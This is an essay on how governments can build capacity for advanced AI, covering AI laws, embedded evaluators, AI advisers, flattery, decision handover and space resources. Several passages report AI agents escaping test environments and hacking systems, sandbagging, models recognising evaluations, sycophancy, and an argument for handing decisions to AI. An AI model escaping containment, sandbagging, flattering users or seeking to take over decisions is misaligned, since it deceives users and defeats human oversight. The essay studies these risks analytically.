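Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one. If a measure works, it makes the good transition one percentage point more likely. With a 5% chance of working, the measure is worth

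0.05 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $50 billion

A benefit of $50 billion would easily pay for any hiring or testing programme a legislature is likely to consider, but it would be a thousand times the cost only if the measure cost $50 million or less. If success raised the chance of a good transition by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the measure would be worth $500 million. "Some benefit" is therefore too vague to support the claim of a thousandfold return.

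Measures can also backfire. If there is a 4% chance that the same measure makes a good transition one point less likely, its value falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. If that chance is 6%, the government shouldn't adopt the measure even if it is free. Assuming higher stakes doesn't change this, because it magnifies the harm as well as the benefit. With $10,000 trillion at stake, a reporting rule that slowed useful research enough to make a good transition a hundredth of a point less likely would do $1 trillion of damage. Someone who believes the stakes are enormous can therefore stop worrying about the budget but has to worry much more about side effects. Winter and Bullock partly accept this, since they warn governments about counterproductive measures and treat harm to innovation as the only drawback that matters.

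Political capital is a harder constraint than money. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so work on a bill to expand CAISI may leave less time for a whistleblower bill. The 5% argument can show that each measure is better than nothing, but not which should go first. Lead times are a better guide. A legislature can pass a reporting duty fairly quickly if a crisis creates the will to do it, but even then it cannot quickly produce experienced staff, so hiring should come first.

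### Laws and powers in December 2026

Some of this capacity already exists. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws, and The Next Web reported on the EU's new powers in August.

| | Status | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
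| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties; independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can test models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

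A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of about $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents at both companies had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission cannot act on dangers that arise before a model reaches the market.

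The US federal government has less capacity. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock were still asking Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it more money and a wider mandate. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that an executive order in June created a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models and ruled out any requirement for a licence before release. According to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, the department set up a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. The task force may help punish misuse, but prosecutors are not well placed to find out what the next model can do.

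The largest gap relative to the list of proposals is therefore confidential reporting to the US government. The states have mainly required companies to publish information, which is sensible given Winter and Bullock's doubt that most states could handle secret technical reports securely. But the federal government, which has the intelligence agencies and most of the relevant expertise, still depends on what companies choose to share.

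### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now have some of the access that governments lack. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

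A METR review published that October illustrates how such access can reveal problems that transparency laws alone would not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

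METR has less power than bank examiners because it can only publish, whereas they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. The companies also chose their evaluators and could presumably let the agreements lapse. A government could build on the arrangement by guaranteeing the evaluators' access in law and requiring them to report serious dangers to an agency, but it would still need its own experts to decide how to respond.

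### Harm that comes before the rules

Supporters of stricter rules object that capacity doesn't prevent harm by itself. If a company trains a model in 2028 that helps someone start a pandemic, a rule that regulators planned to write in 2029 will come too late, however capable they are. Some of these critics would ban certain research now. Others would require developers to prove a system safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids any potentially dangerous activity until someone has shown that it's safe.

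Winter and Bullock reply that this version would forbid almost every important technology. Milder versions require weighing the downsides of acting against those of not acting, and Winter and Bullock think these could be compatible with their own approach. They also doubt that the prospect of unlimited harm is enough to decide the question, because AI might prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one, and authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies stopped. They add that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so even people who want one should support measures that can pass.

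That last argument is a persuasive guide to which bills to support this year, but it doesn't resolve the objection. Capacity works best against dangers that come with some warning, or whose first instance people can survive and learn from. Where the first serious failure might be irreversible, governments need at least a few binding rules beforehand, even crude ones.

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. The power would work only if the department could recognise a dangerous system, so stricter regulation also requires government capacity.

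### Resilience without superintelligence

Society can also prepare for harm that regulators fail to prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for "resilience", which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning the models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. For example, a hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a stolen model, a freely available one or no model at all.

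Their essay announces a new research organisation and explains its outlook with a two-by-two chart. The axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects in the world. Many heads of AI companies take only AI's potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. Defenders of existing professions and procedures often take only the obstacles seriously, and may try to preserve them even when change would help, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

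In medicine, for instance, they would ask which parts of a slow clinical trial a computer simulation could replace, and how regulators would have to change to accept the results. Such practical institutional reforms would be useful even if AI progress slowed next year.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet. A newer essay accepts that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but it doesn't assume that this leads to superintelligence. In early tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These results are useful evidence about the models tested, but they can go out of date within months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

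On their view, the case for building capacity depends less on transformative AI in Winter and Bullock's sense. If people and organisations change slowly, governments may have more time than the idea of an intelligence explosion suggests, but their own reforms will also be slow because governments are organisations too. Meanwhile, some companies are adopting AI faster than they can make it safe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that this is happening in American critical infrastructure, where AI is becoming part of core operations. Keeping a manual backup now lets an operator choose later how far to rely on AI, a choice it may lose if it dismisses the staff who could run the system by hand.

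### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries more about acting too early. He argues that later decisions have to build on early rules, even mistaken ones. He also thinks AI may transform government, so rules written for today's agencies could preserve institutions that will soon make little sense.

Winter and Bullock agree with him about path dependence, which is why they want to postpone detailed rules. But early rules don't always last, and they are easier to repeal before companies and officials depend on them. Colorado passed a broad law against "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024, postponed its start, and had repealed it by July 2026. That month, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a federal proposal that still singled out the Colorado law.

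Ball's argument also applies to capacity, because a new agency acquires offices, a budget and supporters in the legislature, all of which make it hard to close. If AI soon lets twenty officials do the work of five hundred, a government that hires five hundred now will have an agency with far more staff than it needs.

Governments should build capacity in forms that are easy to change, such as fixed-term appointments and a reserve of outside experts, rather than a large permanent staff. They still need some experts of their own, because without them they cannot judge which AI tools to trust.

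In the meantime, Ball proposes that private bodies certify AI developers that choose to take part, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Competing private regulators might adapt faster than a ministry and would probably find it easier to use AI in their own work. Winter and Bullock support the general idea, but point out that the government would still have to decide which certifiers were competent and withdraw approval from the bad ones. Otherwise developers could shop for the most lenient certifier. Private bodies also cannot impose rules on a company that refuses to take part.

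### State power and industry's interests

Libertarians fear that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that he cannot rule this out, but argues that an unprepared government may be more dangerous, because it is more likely to act harshly and clumsily when the public suddenly demands regulation. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted that the US government will take over the development of advanced AI in a crash programme, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Officials with good information and other workable plans would be under less pressure to take over AI development.

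Abuse of power is a more serious danger. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in contract negotiations. People might want officials to have those powers in a real emergency, but because such powers can be abused, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that do badly on tests of whether they refuse illegal orders.

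Their list is safer than a list of emergency powers, but a government that wanted to punish an AI company could still search its confidential safety reports for an excuse. Independent regulators would reduce this danger, but a reader of Bullock's article noted that in June 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Secrecy adds to the problem. In September a watchdog group sued the Trump administration for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Congress could require an agency to publish every order it gives a developer, with technical details removed, and to share the full version with members of both parties.

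Other critics suspect that the position is convenient for industry, because AI companies can avoid strict rules while appearing responsible, and preparation can go on indefinitely. The companies do support many of these measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for CAISI, and some developers have asked for mandatory audits. Bullock argues that companies will benefit because a capable government can regulate in a more targeted way.

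Company support doesn't make a policy bad, and it makes the policy easier to pass. But the critics have found a real weakness in radical optionality, which does not specify when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock say only that strong regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. By then companies may have enough influence to prevent it. Legislators could reduce this danger by attaching an if-then commitment to each new power, or by setting a date on which they must vote on whether to regulate. Companies that support preparation in good faith should have little reason to object to either.

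### The fight over federal preemption

In the United States, both sides of the argument over state AI laws can say they are keeping options open. The Constitution lets Congress override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption fear that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, and that the strictest large state would in effect decide for the whole country. Opponents want states to be able to experiment while Congress decides what to do.

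In 2025 House Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing almost any AI regulation for ten years. A later version cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

Winter and Bullock think frontier AI should eventually be mainly a federal responsibility, but they opposed the 2025 plan because it would have removed the state laws without replacing them. Congress passes so few laws that it would probably not have reversed the ban or filled the gap. If Congress had a 20% chance of passing a federal standard in any year, the chance of it passing none in three years would be 0.8³, or about 51%, and states could do nothing in the meantime. Winter and Bullock add that Congress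 had never preempted nearly all state regulation of an emerging technology without first deciding how to regulate it.

They would have Congress preempt state laws one subject at a time, as it adopts a federal approach to each. If Congress passed a federal transparency duty, for example, it could override state transparency duties in the same bill. Congress could also decide that a subject needs no regulation, as it largely did with air fares in 1978, but it should decide that before it stops the states from acting.

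Later bills have moved towards this. A June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the leading AI companies would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

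In July Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

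In April, Winter and Bullock called the problem of conflicting state rules almost purely hypothetical. The problem is now real but small, since a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet New York's deadline and usually California's too. The case for a quick freeze is therefore weak, and three years is a long time if AI will transform strategic research in about five, which is the just-in-time essay's central guess.

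A federal standard for the largest developers would still be better than several state ones, particularly if it included the confidential reporting that states cannot easily manage. If the standard is a minimum, states can add to it when they see a danger that Congress missed. If it is a maximum, companies get one set of rules, but everyone depends on Congress to notice when those rules are out of date. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring an agency to update the standard every year, and by letting states legislate again on any subject where the agency misses its deadline.

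## Making AI advice available, reliable and used

A government that has built up its staff and powers still has to decide how to use them. Leaving a decision until AI can help means relying on an AI adviser that does not exist yet, and on future officials who are able and willing to use its advice. People can do a good deal about both in advance.

### Bringing useful advice forward

One of the projects Forethought recommends is making AI good at "macrostrategy" sooner. Macrostrategy covers very large questions, such as how to design institutions for digital beings or which new technologies will be dangerous. Forethought thinks a serious effort could bring this ability forward by three to six months.

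A lead of a few months could matter a lot because the supply of AI research may be growing quickly. If it grows 25-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse derived from past trends, a three-month lead means 2.2 times as much research on any given date, and a six-month lead five times as much.

AI models' strategic skill tends to lag behind their other skills, partly because good strategic work is hard to recognise. Few of the people who rate models' answers during training are good strategists, and models have few examples of excellent strategic thinking to learn from. Forethought suggests paying people such as philosophy graduate students to write and rate arguments. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have collected a set of rated arguments, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably take dozens of times more ratings. Tests of strategic skill would also have to distinguish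 good reasoning from agreeableness and a habit of avoiding taboo conclusions.

Running the models would be the largest cost, and Forethought suggests budgeting well over $100 million for it. If each person used AI as heavily as the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers did in August, $100 million would support about 57 people for a year. Computing power will be hardest to get when it is most useful, because AI companies will want it for their own research. Forethought therefore proposes signing contracts now for future computing power and early access to new models.

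It gives no calculation for the figure of three to six months. Training examples made for today's models may also be of little use for models in 2028. The contracts, and people who know how to manage large numbers of AI researchers, should stay useful for longer.

### Secure access for officials

In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warned that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Price became a smaller obstacle that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1.

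Secrecy is a harder problem. A diplomat cannot paste a rival's private negotiating position into an ordinary chatbot. The diplomat's ministry needs a model running on secure computers, permission to use it with classified documents, and an agreement that the developer will not see the questions. Security approvals often take many months, and models can improve a great deal in that time, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. An agency that approves the secure system once, and then only briefly checks each new model, will fall less far behind.

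Officials also need more than one supplier of AI advice. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. An agency that relied on them could have lost its source of advice during a crisis.

Access to good AI advice doesn't guarantee a better decision. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave almost 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some left important details out of what they told the model, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Newer models may ask better questions, but officials would still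 benefit from practising with AI advice on real decisions before an emergency.

Some leaders will understand the advice and reject it. In 1964 and 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, repeatedly warned President Johnson against a larger war in Vietnam. Johnson heard him out and sent more troops. Legislators can't force a leader to take good advice, but they can make ignoring it more awkward. If a British government sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one its independent climate advisers recommend, it has to publish its reasons. A similar rule could apply to AI advice on subjects that governments can discuss in public.

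### Access beyond a few companies

AI companies usually have their strongest models before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that many people can use, understand and help shape, and against leaving control to a few. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a small group with much better advice than everyone else would be hard to hold to account.

For that purpose, courts, legislatures and opposition parties need access most. If a president's AI adviser finds a way around a constitutional limit, a court with an equally good adviser might spot it. A legislature could insist on receiving any model the executive uses for advice on the same day the executive does. This would not require releasing the model to the public, where it might help someone design a biological weapon.

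Unequal access could also make treaties harder to reach. A country that knows its rival has a far better adviser may refuse even a fair offer, because it can't rule out a trick it has missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the deal. Both governments would have to trust the delegates, so they would probably need to test them together on something less important first.

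### The character of an adviser

Two AI advisers of equal ability can give very different help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts an adviser that will help a politician pursue any selfish aim with one that helps only with aims that benefit society. Developers decide much about how an adviser will behave in advance. OpenAI does this partly through its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

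OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) describes a Model Spec reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Honesty includes the model being truthful about what it is unsure of.

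Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to advice. A model should consider how the user might respond if given missing facts or more time to think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. Under this rule, an adviser would tell a minister about to send an angry ultimatum what the ultimatum might lead to, then leave the choice to the minister.

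Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a hard case. An AI is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then gives an order that may be unconstitutional. If the AI refuses whenever it has a slight doubt, it takes over the work of the courts, but if it refuses only when it is certain, a clever lawyer could persuade it to follow almost any order. Someone has to choose a point between these extremes before the order comes.

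OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow its updated Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Forethought wants an independent organisation to compare models' behaviour with their developers' published rules, including in long conversations and when many AI systems interact. It also wants tests for hidden loyalties. Governments could ask for notice whenever a developer changes the rules for an AI adviser they already use.

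### Flattery

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected competition to favour honest models because they assumed users would prefer them. Later evidence counts against that assumption. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 2,400 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

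A company that trains its models on users' ratings may be training them to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Flattery is especially dangerous in an adviser to leaders, who often hear too little disagreement already. As a simple precaution, two officials can consult the AI separately, one claiming the plan as their own and the other claiming to oppose it. If the AI agrees with both, its support is no evidence that the plan is good.

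### How accurate current advice is

Forecasting is one of the few parts of policy advice that people can score. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters on questions about events that have not yet happened. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, after an adjustment for difficulty. If the trend at the time continued, models would catch up in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. The human lead may already be gone. But accuracy on forecasts that come due within months is little evidence of how well a model can foresee the effects of a treaty over twenty years.

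An adviser also has to recognise when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The last column shows what these rates would mean for an official if every model knew 60% of the answers.

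| Model | How often it guesses when it doesn't know | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

The differences are large enough that a ministry should consider this figure as well as overall ability. A confident wrong answer may end up in a treaty, whereas an official only loses some time when a model declines to answer.

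*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 moral dilemmas slightly above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. The ratings show that people found the advice thoughtful and trustworthy, but they are weaker evidence that it was right. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that models could change their recommendation when only the wording of the question changed. The models also had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did, which would matter a great deal if a government asked them whether to act or wait.

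Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. It is unclear how seriously to take this result, since the models were playing leaders instead of advising them and may have treated the crisis as a game. Still, governments should test a model in many simulated crises before using it in a real one.

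### Advice that nobody can check

Most of the questions people want to defer have no known answer to check an AI's advice against. Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, and people are also less able to tell how well an AI performs on the open-ended ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust through forecasts and mathematics, and that this trust "could even generalise" to more controversial subjects, though it is harder to say whether it should.

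Suppose an official sees two equally likely explanations for an AI adviser's excellent record. The adviser may reason well about everything and be right 90% of the time. Or it may have learned mainly from problems with clear answers, and be right 90% of the time on those but only 50% of the time on open-ended questions. Testing it on a thousand more questions with clear answers won't show which explanation is right, because it would do equally well either way. The official should therefore expect it to be right about 70% of the time on open-ended questions.

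Ten open-ended questions would help far more. If the adviser gets nine of them right, the first explanation becomes about 40 times as likely as the second, and the official can be 97.5% sure of it. But it is hard to find open-ended questions whose answers eventually become known. Old negotiations are one source, because archives sometimes show what each side would have accepted. Researchers could ask an adviser to propose terms and compare them with the record, provided the adviser doesn't already know what happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention training a model on texts in chronological order, so that it can predict the events of 2016 after learning only about the years up to 2015, though they say this may be difficult.

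Consulting several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they learned from the same texts and share the same blind spots, the majority may be no better than one of them. How convincing advice sounds is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

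People can rely on some advice without trusting the adviser much. If AI finds a compromise that nobody had thought of, both sides in a negotiation can read it and decide whether they like it, as mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found. They might miss a loophole, but they can judge the text itself. If AI reports that it is safe to wait another two years, they have little to go on except how far they trust the AI. It makes sense to defer questions sooner and with more confidence when people will be able to judge the answers for themselves.

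### METR's review of Anthropic

An AI adviser might also reason well but have different goals from its users. It would then have strong reason to answer checkable questions honestly, because a good record would make people believe it later.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered how well a leading company can rule this out. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access the company announced that month, and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

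They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a problem for anyone who plans to defer decisions until AI can advise, because by about the time AI is able enough to do that, its abilities will no longer be limited enough to be reassuring.

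Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. It also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms across many tasks. This could be very hard to detect in an AI adviser, since each memo might look reasonable even if all of them were biased in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that the models learned in training to pass them. OpenAI's new rules require models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. Tests would reveal more about a model that followed this rule, but testers would first have to establish that it does.

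Outside reviewers cannot always share what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the redacted evidence. Readers have to trust METR about a company they can't inspect, which is better than having to trust the company. A government could do better still by sending cleared officials to read the full version.

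### Advice and handing over decisions

People remain free, at least formally, to reject AI advice. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI could betray them and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when AI acts on its own, officially or in practice. A minister who signs whatever an AI adviser recommends, with no way to check the advice, has handed over trust and arguably the decision as well.

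In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about this. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

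Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less so for a system that decides a million welfare claims, because deciding that many claims amounts to a good part of governing.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, because it could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than they are, and fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without a handover would probably have less than 1% of the value of the best future, because people would get difficult moral questions wrong or not care about the answers. The essay compares the handover to electing representatives, who also decide on other people's behalf.

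Voters can remove their representatives, however, and might not be able to remove a superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that before a full handover to AI, there should be strong evidence that it is not scheming. It should also be very good at philosophy, have stable preferences that still respond to good reasons, and have managed lower-stakes work such as running a company. There should also first be a period in which people make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI.

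These conditions are sensible, but people would have to judge whether AI met them, and most of them concern the qualities that are hardest to check. The essay suggests surveying philosophers to test AI's philosophical ability, but such a survey might reward whatever philosophers already find persuasive. The case for a long period of consultation is much stronger than the case for what comes after it, and people can accept the consultation without deciding on the rest.

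Institutions could still gradually hand decisions to AI without choosing to. An official who has to approve or reject 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Managers can test whether the official is really deciding by including some seriously flawed recommendations and counting how many the official approves. For a few decisions, governments can rule out a handover in advance. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

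### Keeping human skills

Even a successful AI adviser can leave its users less able to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

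People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

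A foreign ministry could lose its skills in the same way. If AI drafts every proposal, officials will get plenty of practice at reviewing but little at working out options, choosing between them under pressure and carrying out the choice. Their reviews may get worse too, since people learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it. Nobody is likely to notice while the AI performs well. If the ministry also stops training negotiators and a tenth of them leave each year, fewer than half will remain after seven years. The ministry would then find it hard to take the work back if the AI proved untrustworthy or its supplier cut off access.

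The ministry needs to preserve only the skills it would use to judge the adviser's work or to manage without it. One way is to have negotiators handle some real negotiations from start to finish without AI, beginning with those where a worse result would do little harm. In the rest, they could write down their own recommendation before they see the adviser's. This takes extra time, but it gives them practice and gives the ministry a record of where the recommendations differed and which turned out to be right.

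## Worked cases: space resources and digital minds

A ministry with skilled staff and a good AI adviser still has to choose which questions to take up now. Space and digital minds are useful cases because informed people disagree about whether to work on them yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends early work on each, while *Which questions can't we punt?* would postpone most of it. Both sides expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about how much people can usefully do beforehand.

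### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a space treaty in June 1966, when either might still have reached the moon first. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature seven months later and came into force in October 1967. More than 115 countries have joined, including every major space power.

Under the treaty, all countries are free to explore and use space, but none may claim territory there, whether by declaring sovereignty, occupying a place or using it. Nobody may put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the moon. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and are responsible to other governments for it.

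The treaty bars countries from claiming a lunar crater, but it has no rule on who owns material, such as ice, that a company digs out of one. Some lawyers compare the ice to fish, which a crew may keep even though nobody owns the high seas. Others think mining is a way of claiming a place by using it, which the treaty forbids. There is also no rule for sharing the proceeds, and no international body that can allocate sites.

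In 1979 governments tried to fill this gap with the Moon Agreement. Its members promised to set up an international regime for mining once mining was "about to become feasible". This was an if-then commitment with a vague trigger. None of the three countries that have launched people into space has ratified the agreement. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell whatever they extract. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

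### The Artemis Accords and UNISPACE IV

The Artemis Accords are American-led principles for exploring the moon and other celestial bodies. The United States and seven other countries launched them in October 2020, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* reports that they had 70 members by July 2026. The Accords take the permissive view of mining, stating that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Members may also declare temporary safety zones around their operations and expect others to coordinate with them before entering.

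The Accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed them. SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) points out that they cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or national security. But what governments do repeatedly can affect how courts and diplomats later interpret a treaty. In 2020 NASA signed four contracts, one of them for $1, to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies for a total of $25,001. Its main aim was to establish that companies can own and sell what they collect.

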